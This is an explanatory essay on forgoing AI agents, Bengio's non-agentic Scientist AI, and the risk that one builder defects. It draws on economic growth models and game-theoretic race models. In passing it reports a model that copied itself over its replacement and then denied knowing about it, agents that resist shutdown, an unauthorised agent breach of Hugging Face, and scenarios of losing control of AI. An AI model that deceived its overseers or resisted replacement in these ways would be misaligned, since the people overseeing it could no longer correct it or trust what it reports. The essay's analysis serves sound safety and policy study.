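# Unilateral defection and the coordination problem in forgoing AI agents

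## What it means to forgo AI agents, and how one builder could undo it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by choosing and taking actions over many steps with little human direction. A non-agentic AI system answers, predicts or explains without pursuing goals of its own in the world. Some scientists think that the gravest dangers of advanced AI come from agents, and that people could keep most of AI's benefits, especially in science and medicine, without them. This view motivates the avoidance strategy, which is to not build agents, at least above some level of capability. The strategy is vulnerable to defection. If one company or government openly or secretly builds or runs forbidden agents while the rest refrain, the others' restraint may protect nobody.

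Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, is a leading advocate of non-agentic AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explained why they fear agents and proposed a non-agentic alternative called Scientist AI. That year Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it.

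### What makes a system an agent

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to learn and reason with it. Affordances are the actions a system can take, and so the changes it can make in the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, conscious but unable to move, may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, other things being equal. A chess program has this preference because its designers built it to win. An ordinary classifier, which sorts images by fitting the probabilities in its data, does not, though it would acquire a preference of a sort if its designer made one category count double.

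A language model that has only learned the statistics of human text is not goal-directed on this definition. Developers usually add goals afterwards through reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Access to a browser or a bank account then widens the model's affordances.

Scientist AI's designers claim that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and affordances to bring about a loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop it. Removing any one of the three should therefore prevent most such cases. A self-driving car, for example, has goals and a steering wheel, but it has too little knowledge outside driving to outwit its owners. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence and drops the goals, and as a backup its designers also limit its affordances to a single kind of output, a probability. The argument is conceptual,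 and it covers most cases rather than all of them because a user can supply the goal that the system lacks.

### One task, done two ways

Suppose a laboratory wants a drug against a bacterium that resists existing antibiotics. With an agent, the researchers state the goal and give it a budget, an internet connection and control of the laboratory's robots. The agent reads the literature, picks a molecule, orders the ingredients, runs the test, discards failures and tries again. After several hundred rounds it delivers a compound. People chose the goal and see the result, but the agent made the decisions in between. If the stated goal was to kill the bacteria in the dish, a compound that also kills human cells would meet that goal.

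In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues describe, Scientist AI would use the existing data to assign probabilities to competing theories of how the bacterium resists treatment. It would then propose experiments to distinguish between them. Researchers would decide which experiments to run, carry them out, and add the results to the data, and the cycle would start again. At any point they could ask it a question, such as how likely a compound is to damage the liver at a given dose, and get a probability with an explanation.

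The system favours experiments by how much uncertainty they should remove. Write T for the theory, O for the outcome of an experiment e, and H for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

gain(e) = H(T) − expected H(T | O)

If theories A and B are equally probable, the uncertainty is one bit. A test that comes out positive nine times in ten under A and one time in ten under B removes about 0.53 bits on average. A test that comes out positive half the time under both theories removes none. The calculation uses only these probabilities and includes no reward for finding a cure.

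So the two systems may know the same amount about bacteria. They differ in whether a person or the system turns an answer into the next action, and that boundary is easy to cross. When an audience member asked after a talk whether people could turn such a system into an agent, Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, brought up the design of experiments himself. He said that each piece of that machinery is non-agentic, but that the pieces connected together, with a safety filter, make up something agentic.

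### Why avoidance looks like a way round alignment

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Bengio and colleagues attribute the difficulty of alignment to how developers train agents. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as with the bacteria in the dish. Even when they reward the right thing, the system may learn something else. In one well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was normally at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

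Another worry is that AI agents may develop goals that nobody set. A system that keeps running is better placed to reach almost any goal, so training for other ends can also produce behaviour that resists shutdown. Models first learn from text written by people, who want to survive, and this encourages the same behaviour. Bengio cautions in a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, that "seek" and "try" are shorthand. A system trained by trial and error behaves as if it pursued whatever its training rewarded, and the argument doesn't depend on the system being conscious.

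The evidence in Yoshua Bengio's 2025 talk came from controlled experiments. In one of them, a model found in its files that a new version was about to replace it, copied itself into the new version's place, and claimed not to know what had happened when a person asked. More recent evidence comes from outside the laboratory. OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of AI agents had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, without authorisation in July 2026. Bengio called such autonomous action the central threat, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

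He argues that an AI system does grave, deliberate harm only if it has both the capability and something like an intention. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would stop capabilities from growing, so he focuses on preventing the intention. Every loss-of-control scenario he knows of involves a goal-seeking system. If his argument is right, people who build no agents can use very capable AI without first solving alignment. The 2025 paper argues that people should either not build superintelligent agents, meaning agents that surpass human intelligence, or find out how to make them safe first.

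Avoiding agents still leaves the technical problem of showing that the substitute has no goals. Scientist AI, an attempt to solve this problem, consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. Its designers want it to separate "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so that it explains human claims instead of imitating the people who make them. They also forbid any training signal that depends on what happens in the world after the system answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) contrasts a scientist, who tries to understand the world, with an agent, which tries to change the world to get what it wants.

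Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned this into a formal argument. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a safety filter, would push the risk of some specified harm above a set threshold. They then prove, under stated assumptions, that

probability of training a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error, counted before training starts, and C is the factor by which training could raise that share. The paper predicts that R will be tiny, because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers, and that C will be modest, because nothing in the training rewards such coordination. The theorem proves neither prediction. The paper also specifies what the data-labeling step must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it.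 The result is a reason to think the design is promising, but it doesn't show that a frontier-scale system would be safe.

Even a complete proof would cover only the predictor. The paper excludes from its scope both the misuse of an honest predictor and the safety of agents that someone builds around it. Forgoing agents therefore avoids the alignment problem only for those who forgo them, and only as long as nobody else builds one.

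### Two separate harms

A defector can hurt those who refrain in two ways, and it helps to keep them apart because either can occur without the other.

One danger is competitive, and it arises even if nobody loses control of an AI system. If the defector's agents work as intended, the defector gains labour, research and perhaps weapons that the others have denied themselves. In his 2025 talk, Bengio described a world in which a couple of countries and a few companies have superintelligent AI, have learned to make it safe, and use it to dominate everyone else economically, politically and militarily. How large the advantage would be is a separate question, but fear of it is enough to make restraint look like a sacrifice.

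The other harm is that if the defector's agents escape control, countries that never built any are as exposed as the country that did. Having friendly AI may not protect them much. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an uncontrolled system that prepares a pandemic virus in secret. Defenders might use AI to design a vaccine quickly, but trials and manufacturing would still take months or years, and the attacker could release more viruses in the meantime.

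The two harms reinforce each other. A government that expects to fall behind has a reason to build agents too, and each additional builder adds another chance for something to go wrong. Bengio compares the international problem to that of nuclear weapons, which it resembles only in part. A state that acquires a bomb in breach of a treaty normally still decides whether to use it, whereas a state that builds a misaligned agent may not be able to control what the agent does.

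### Who might defect, and why

States have the most to gain militarily, and they can hide a programme behind official secrecy. Companies defect for revenue or survival. Small groups usually lack the means to train a leading model, but they can use one that somebody else has published or leaked. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. Bengio said in his talk that users of such models can delete the safety code or retrain the model to remove its restrictions. Leaks have a similar effect. Bengio returned to this risk in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, where he said that models can leak and others can copy the methods. If one large company defects, many small groups could therefore gain the means to do the same.

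Open and secret defection also call for different responses. A government that announces it is leaving an agreement gives the others time to apply pressure or leave too. A secret builder benefits from their restraint for longer, and no outsider checks its precautions. Secrecy does limit the builder, because a company can hide agents it uses only for its own research but has to show them to customers if it wants to sell them.

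Motive matters mainly because it determines what could change a defector's mind. Many builders act out of competition: they would prefer that nobody built dangerous agents, but they expect their rivals to go ahead. A credible promise that the rivals will stop may be enough for them. Others do not believe in the risk. Bengio and colleagues mention people who find it intuitively insignificant, and suspect these people of motivated reasoning, since money and self-image both favour carrying on. A promise from rivals does little to change these builders' minds, but evidence might do more. Some people want the harm or do not mind it, including terrorists and a few who would welcome more intelligent machines replacing humanity. Neither promises nor evidence will change their minds, so the remaining option is to deny them the means to build such agents. Bengio and colleagues also say that well-meaning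 people might give an AI system a drive to preserve itself because they want a more human-like companion.

### What the advocates concede

The strategy's advocates already recognize this problem. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio names the commercial value of automating human tasks as one of the forces behind the rapid rise in agentic abilities. The 2025 paper adds that competition between companies and between countries selects for more agentic and autonomous, and therefore more dangerous, systems. It says that from the standpoint of game theory, "the only solution to such tragic 'games' is global coordination". When an audience member at the 2025 talk asked how to convince the top laboratories not to develop agents, Bengio answered, "We're not going to be able to do that." He said that the companies believe their survival is at stake and that only regulation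 and governance could restrain them.

The case for Scientist AI includes the hope that people may find it easier to agree on rules against the most dangerous kind of AI if they can get many of the expected benefits safely. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. A country that already has AI-designed medicines gives up less by forgoing agents than a country with no advanced AI at all. But a defector can use Scientist AI for medicine and run agents as well, so it is tempted by the extra gain from agents on top of the safe benefits. Good non-agentic systems reduce that temptation only where they do the same work as an agent nearly as well.

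The authors write that regulations and treaties can reduce but not eliminate the risk that hostile actors turn a non-agentic system into a dangerous agent. They therefore also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by agents that others build anyway.

Coordination has also become harder to ask for since they wrote. In early 2025 they described the leading companies as increasingly focused on building generalist agents. By 2026 Bengio was telling 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit that publishes long interviews, that the world is "demanding and building" agents, and that the next step in his own programme after guardrails is an agentic Scientist AI with the same safety guarantees. Governments have begun to fund the alternative, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million (US$216 million). But businesses already want and run agents,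 so a strict version of the avoidance strategy would now mean taking agents away from people who have them. A version with a capability ceiling would require less, since it could allow today's agents and forbid only stronger ones. This is closer to what Bengio urged in the CBS News interview, where he called for a stop to the advance towards ever more capable systems.

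## What a builder of agents stands to gain

How much a builder loses by forgoing agents depends on how much more they can do than the best system still permitted. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous researcher Gwern, makes the best-known case that the difference is large. ("Tool AI" is an older name for non-agentic AI.) Gwern argues that agents are worth more because they act without waiting for a person, and that they also become more intelligent because a system that chooses its own actions learns and reasons better.

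### The cost of waiting for a person

The argument about delay rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If people account for a share h of the total time, and the AI system does the rest s times faster than before, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

The speed-up cannot exceed 1/h, however large s becomes. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision at a high-frequency trading firm, so no improvement to the algorithm can make the firm trade more than twice as fast.

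The same formula shows why the temptation grows as AI improves. Take a task that needs five hours of AI work and five hours of human review:

| Speed of the AI system | Time with review | Time without review | Gain from removing the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 hours | 5 hours | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 5.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 5.05 hours | 0.05 hours | 101 times |

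Gwern argues that a firm will at some point replace the person with an AI system, even one that is worse in other respects. In "advanced chess", where people compete with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Human players now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

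The law applies to the time one piece of work takes, so a firm can still raise its total output by hiring more reviewers or checking only a sample. In many fields, neither the person nor the AI system is the slowest step. If human decisions take up 2% of a ten-year drug programme, removing them saves about ten weeks, because the trials still take as long. Agents should therefore have their largest advantage in combat and in work that happens entirely on computers, such as trading and software. Their advantage should be much smaller in medicine, where advocates of non-agentic AI expect many of its benefits.

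### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern considers the argument about intelligence the more important one. Suppose a drug becomes toxic at some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and researchers want to find that dose to within one milligram. They would need something like a thousand tests if they picked doses at random, but only ten if each new dose split the remaining range in half. Gwern notes that, at least in simple problems, choosing the data can cut the number of examples needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

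AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a more practical case. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could reach positions that never occurred in the human games and learn which moves won.

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and just answer questions. This holds for the best achievable performance, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof doesn't account for the cost of training the agent or whether anyone can control it.

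Many of the essay's examples are also not agents in the sense that worries Bengio. Gwern counts it as an action when a neural network focuses on one part of an image, or when software picks the settings for its own training. Neither requires a system that pursues goals in the world. Scientist AI also picks informative experiments, so it could find the toxic dose in ten tests too, though it would have to wait for people between tests. Where people can carry out the chosen tests, the agent's advantage in learning is mostly speed. Self-play is different because it takes far more trials than people could supervise one by one.

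Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied to Gwern that most of a language model's intelligence comes from non-agentic prediction. He estimated that developers of models like GPT-3.5 used 99.9% of the computation to teach the model to predict the next word in a fixed body of text. A comparatively small amount of further training then turned the model into a chatbot or an agent. A system that had to act and wait for a reward each time could never get through as many training steps.

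Barak's reply weakens the claim that tools must be less intelligent than agents, but it weakens it less as developers put more computation into reinforcement learning. The reply doesn't affect the argument about delay. Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. If he is right, defecting would also be easier, because a defector could start from a permitted predictor and add only the last layer.

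Companies have bet on agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, attributes this to user demand and investor enthusiasm. It adds that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. However, its examples of models taking unwanted initiative don't show that every highly capable system must do so.

### RAND's estimate of the economic gain

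Sytsma (2025) tried to estimate the difference in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, written for the American research organisation RAND. He compared two extreme futures for an advanced economy. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents do any job at least as well as a person, and firms can create more of them by buying more computing hardware.

Both economies follow a standard growth model:

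output = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

K is physical capital, such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, and L is labour. In Tool World, L is the number of human workers. Agent World adds ω times the number of agents, where ω is the number of people whose work one agent can do, between one and ten. The number of agents depends on the stock of computing hardware, which firms buy with part of the economy's output. More output pays for more agents, which produce more output. From a start date between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can also grow faster than the hardware.

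Technology improves through research:

increase in A per year = λ × R × A^0.45

R is research effort, and λ is a constant that Sytsma set to match recent growth. Because the exponent on A is less than one, a fixed number of researchers produces slower percentage growth as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 1.1 and 1.9 times as productive. In Agent World, agents join the research workforce, and each does the work of between one and 20 human researchers.

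Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges each time.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6), and its GDP in 2045 averages 3.55 times that of Tool World. Sytsma rounds this to 3.6 in his main findings and writes "three times" and "nearly four times" elsewhere in the report.

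These averages do not seem to fit together at first. An economy that grows at 5.8% for 20 years ends up only about 2.1 times as large as one that grows at 2.0%:

1.058^20 / 1.020^20 ≈ 2.1

A few extreme runs can explain the difference. Sytsma writes that in some runs Agent World's GDP ends up several orders of magnitude above Tool World's. Suppose that in one run out of 1,000 it is 1,000 times as large. That run adds 1.0 to the average ratio, but only about 0.04 points to the average lead in growth. Two such runs would be more than enough to raise the ratio from 2.1 to 3.55, and the ordinary spread between the other runs raises it too. The median lead of 2.6 points describes a typical run better. It leaves Agent World about 1.7 times as large as Tool World after 20 years, which is still an enormous gain by historical standards.

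### How much the model's assumptions matter

Sytsma presents his result as an upper bound, and several of his assumptions favour agents. He assumes that people have solved alignment and that the agents cause no large-scale harm. He also assumes that agents can replace human workers perfectly and that the transition causes no unemployment or political backlash, and his model has no explicit limit on electricity. The number of agents that a unit of hardware can support affects the results most. Sytsma varies this number across a thousandfold range and classes it among the parameters with no direct evidence. In about 2% of the runs, agents are so inefficient and short of hardware that Tool World comes out slightly ahead.

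Tool World is also slow by definition, because human population growth limits it. AI tools don't directly help anyone outside research, and even there they can't quite double a researcher's output, so after 20 years the economy is only 3% larger than it would be without AI. If non-agentic AI helped science as much as its advocates hope, it would fall outside Sytsma's range. If it raised growth to 3% a year, Agent World's lead at its mean growth rate would shrink from 2.1 times to 1.7. Tools would have to raise growth to nearly 6% a year to close the gap.

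The gains are also concentrated in runs where agents take over research almost completely. Growth is only marginally faster than in Tool World when agents make up less than a quarter of researchers. When their share is above 90%, the lead by 2045 is more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points a year; the report gives different figures in different passages. Sytsma infers that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. But the agents' share in a run depends largely on how cheap and capable they are, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a policy that holds the share down. If Sytsma is right, a secret programme small enough to stay hidden would miss most of the economic gain. A rule that allowed weak agents and banned stronger ones would give up the explosive growth but little of the growth that comes before it.

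The model also contains only one economy, without trade or rivalry. It compares a world where everybody builds agents with one where nobody does, so it doesn't cover a defector who builds them while others abstain. A country that built agents alone might do better than the model suggests by selling the agents' services to other countries, or worse if those countries stopped selling it chips. A company would keep only part of what its agents added to the economy.

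Sytsma's cost-benefit calculation is less favourable to agents than his headline figures. He estimates that to make up for the output lost through 2045, Tool World's safety would have to be worth a total of 1.2 to 2.8 times one year's GDP, and less the more a planner dislikes risk. He calls this threshold relatively modest, since preventing human extinction would plausibly be worth far more. The threshold rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP if the difference in growth continues after 2045. But he also found that if agents could start copying themselves a year earlier, the gain would be worth about 60% of a year's GDP in the median run. A head start may therefore look very attractive to whoever gets it, even if forgoing agents looks affordable for humanity as a whole.

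### What agents have delivered so far

Software development is the best place to test these expectations, because programmers adopted agents early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the year before.

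The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by about 40%. Supervised agents, which work alongside the developer, brought the total increase to 140%, and autonomous agents, which work alone, brought it to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of software releases by 30%. Autocomplete accounted for a 10% increase in releases and supervised agents for 20%, so autonomous agents can have added little. New apps also became more common in the main app marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps did not rise.

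Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to people, who still have to review the code and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another: it is infinite for perfect substitutes, as in Agent World, and zero when neither input is any use without more of the other. An elasticity of 0.25 is low enough to put a ceiling on the gains. If code and human effort counted equally at one stage of production, and the amount of human effort stayed the same, an unlimited supply of code would raise that stage's output by only 26%:

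(1/2)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

Data from inside companies support the same conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code, but there was no statistically significant rise in the number of software tasks the firms finished, and the data rule out an increase above 12%. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent more of the code back for revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code.

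These results count against the idea that agents already bring their builders large gains. They don't refute Gwern, because Amdahl's law predicts a human bottleneck for as long as people stay in the process. If people are there mainly to catch the agents' mistakes, removing them would produce more bad software, and the extra revisions that Chen and Stratton found suggest that they do catch many mistakes. If agents become reliable enough to need less checking, much of the missing output could appear quickly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that many pull requests (proposals to add code to a project) written by AI already get no review. Both sets of data end in the first half of 2026, so they don't cover later models. Software is also the field where companies use generative AI most, so the results may not carry over to other fields.

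### Military advantage

Unlike economic gains, military gains depend on relative position. Two countries that both double their output are both richer, but neither is safer if both double the speed of their air defences and of the missiles those defences must stop. A country that builds military agents therefore gains the most when its rivals refrain. Much of that gain disappears once they build agents too, but the danger of losing control of the agents remains.

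A modest lead can also matter more in war than in business. A company whose agents produce 10% more software has a slightly better year, but a missile defence system fails completely if human approval takes ten seconds too long. Evidence that agents have so far added little to firms' output would therefore do little to reassure a defence ministry.

Gwern describes this pressure in the American drone programme. The US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and there were signs that the overseers were starting to approve decisions without scrutiny. The Pentagon had insisted that a person would always make the decision, but by 2019 it was writing about autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards. Gwern relies largely on press reports about systems that are simple by today's standards, but the reports show that a military can drift towards autonomy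 without deciding to, through staff shortages and fear of falling behind Russia and China.

A larger economy can also support a stronger military. In the median run of Sytsma's model, the economy of a country with agents becomes 1.7 times as large as its rival's. That country could then spend 1.7 times as much as its rival on its forces while devoting the same share of income to them. Sytsma left conflict out of the model, but he notes that such a divergence could shift the balance of global power.

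### Gains without control

All of this assumes that the builder stays in charge of the agents. Sytsma counts everything the agents produce as a benefit to people, but he acknowledges that this could be wrong if the agents' interests diverged from human welfare or if the returns went mainly to the AI systems themselves. Measured GDP might be just as high in that case, but it would no longer reflect how much the builder had gained.

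Removing human reviewers makes agents more profitable but also harder to control. A reviewer slows a process down, but the delay gives someone time to notice a mistake and stop it. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, an American trading firm that suffered ruinous losses in 2012 when its software malfunctioned. High-frequency traders can't put many people in the loop without losing speed, so it is hard for anyone to find a problem before the losses mount. Knight Capital's staff could eventually switch the software off, but a builder that loses control of a highly capable agent might not be able to. It would then have neither the wealth nor the military lead it built the agent to get.

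## When an actor would refrain, and how many actors must

How much the danger of losing control deters a builder depends on how likely the builder thinks that loss is. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how much this belief affects the builder's decision. Most published models deal with states racing to build superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people. They also apply to the avoidance strategy when the systems being built are agents.

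### Two beliefs, two games

Suppose two rival governments, A and B, each decide whether to build forbidden agents. If neither builds, both score 0. The first government to build working agents gains 100, and its rival loses 100. If there is a disaster, each loses 300. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system affects the outcome. These numbers are illustrative. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the same game in general terms.

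If both governments put the chance of disaster at 10%, a lone builder expects 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60. The other results follow in the same way, with A's score first in each cell:

| Chance of disaster 10% | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −120, 60 |
| A builds | 60, −120 | −30, −30 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, A does better by building whether B refrains (60 rather than 0) or builds (−30 rather than −120). The same is true for B, so both build and score −30, although both would have preferred the 0 they would have scored if neither had built.

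At a 40% chance of disaster, the scores change:

| Chance of disaster 40% | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −180, −60 |
| A builds | −60, −180 | −120, −120 |

Now A prefers to refrain if B refrains, but still prefers to build if B builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Some writers on AI call it a trust dilemma. Restraint is stable as long as each side trusts the other enough. With these scores, A should refrain if it thinks B is less than 50% likely to build. If the chance of disaster were 30%, that threshold would fall to 22%.

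Building alone stops being worthwhile when the chance of disaster exceeds

W / (W + D)

The threshold is W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from a disaster. In the example it is 100/400, or 25%. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 10%, and at 99 times it falls to 1%. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold, though it does affect how much trust a stag hunt requires. The post notes that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, and concludes that an agreement with China should be possible in principle, even by the estimates of people who run AI companies.

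A commenter on the post raised a difficulty with treating a country as a single player. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see a choice between dying in a few decades and living for a very long time. For that person W is enormous, and D may not be many times larger. The leader might then build it even when the risk makes it a bad bet for the country.

### When one side is ahead

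*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which one state can be ahead and what it takes to build superintelligence is uncertain. Each state can race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which makes its system safe but delays it. The key quantity is C, the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

For two equally capable states, when the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, their formulas give three ranges of C. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, where joint restraint and a joint race are both stable. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers these boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that doubts it can win gains less by cutting corners.

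When one state has a large lead, restraint can serve its interests but not its rival's. Suppose the leading state would win nine times in ten if both followed the same policy. When C is between about 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the other state races, whatever the other does. The leader has little to gain from extra speed, but the state behind has almost no chance without it.

The first boundary is low partly because a state that pauses can still win safely later. In the simpler game above, where a state gains nothing by refraining, a 15% risk would deter a lone builder only if disaster were about 5.7 times as bad as winning was good. A pause that ends once the technology is safe should therefore be easier to keep than a promise to forgo agents permanently.

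The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. The 15% is a rough figure from expert surveys. The states choose only once, whereas real governments can watch each other and change course.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) similarly found that countries' choices depend on their beliefs. Countries tend to speed up when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is larger, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, so it can show why countries might slow down but not why they might abstain. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General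 Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, suggests that risks that accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

### What it takes to make compliance pay

An agreement can add inspectors and penalties to these calculations. Suppose one actor is considering defection while everyone else complies. Let G be the gain from working agents, r the builder's own estimate of the chance of disaster, and L what the builder loses if disaster comes, counting the gain it then misses. Let P be the penalty for being caught, and q the chance that the others stop the project in time. An undisturbed project is worth G − rL to the builder, and a project that the others stop costs P, so

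expected value of defecting = (1 − q)(G − rL) − qP

Refraining is worth zero. It therefore pays when

q > (G − rL) / (G − rL + P)

In the example, G is 100 and L is 400, the sum of the 300 in damage and the missed gain of 100. If the penalty is 40 and the builder puts the chance of disaster at 10%, the threshold is 60/(60 + 40), or 60%. At a 25% chance of disaster, the threshold is zero because the project's expected value is zero even if nobody interferes.

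| Builder's estimate of disaster (r) | Value of an undisturbed project | Chance of being stopped needed if P = 40 | Chance needed if P = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 71% | 29% |
| 10% | 60 | 60% | 20% |
| 20% | 20 | 33% | 8% |
| 25% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If a builder believes the risk is 10%, a sixfold increase in the penalty lowers the threshold from 60% to 20%. Convincing the same builder that the risk is 22.5% would lower the threshold by the same amount without changing the penalty. Evidence about the danger can therefore partly substitute for enforcement, but only for builders whom evidence can persuade.

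The formula depends on quantities that nobody can measure well, and G is especially uncertain, as the range of results in Sytsma's growth model showed. L covers only the builder's own loss. If a disaster harmed a company and also killed people in other countries, the company would not count those deaths unless it cared about them. q is the chance of being stopped before the agents work, which is lower than the chance of being found out eventually. How high q can be depends on what inspectors can see.

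The most important omission is the fear that others will defect. The formula assumes that everyone else complies, but in a stag hunt this is exactly what each side doubts. Let x be the chance that a rival builds without being stopped. If the rival does build, joining in turns certain defeat into an even chance of winning, which is worth 100 when there is no disaster, or G(1 − r) on average. The value of an undisturbed project then becomes

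V = (1 − x)(G − rL) + xG(1 − r)

and refraining pays when q exceeds V/(V + P). A builder who puts the risk at 25% needs no inspectors when x is zero. If the builder thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is building in secret, V rises to 15 and the threshold to 27%. At a 50% suspicion, the threshold is 48%. Good inspection therefore helps twice, since it makes a project more likely to fail and gives each party less reason to start one.

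### How a race changes the danger

So far this section has treated the chance of disaster as fixed, but competitors may also make their systems more dangerous by rushing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on who neglects safety.

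A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Consider the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins now fail more often, which costs d/n. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore

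1 − µ/(en)

or zero if µ is at least as large as en. Adding teams or enmity makes disaster more likely, and making skill matter more makes it less likely.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know more. With e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
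| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how strong they are, because they can judge when cutting corners might help. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks. When every team can see the ranking, the leader also cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but it can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take chances, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Armstrong and colleagues think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and they favour encouraging groups to merge.

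The finding about knowledge makes inspections harder to design. Parties to an agreement need to know that their rivals are not building forbidden agents, but knowing how close a rival is to being able to build them could encourage them to race. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a pause more stable. Ideally, an inspection would confirm that a rival is complying without revealing how close it is to being able to build the agents.

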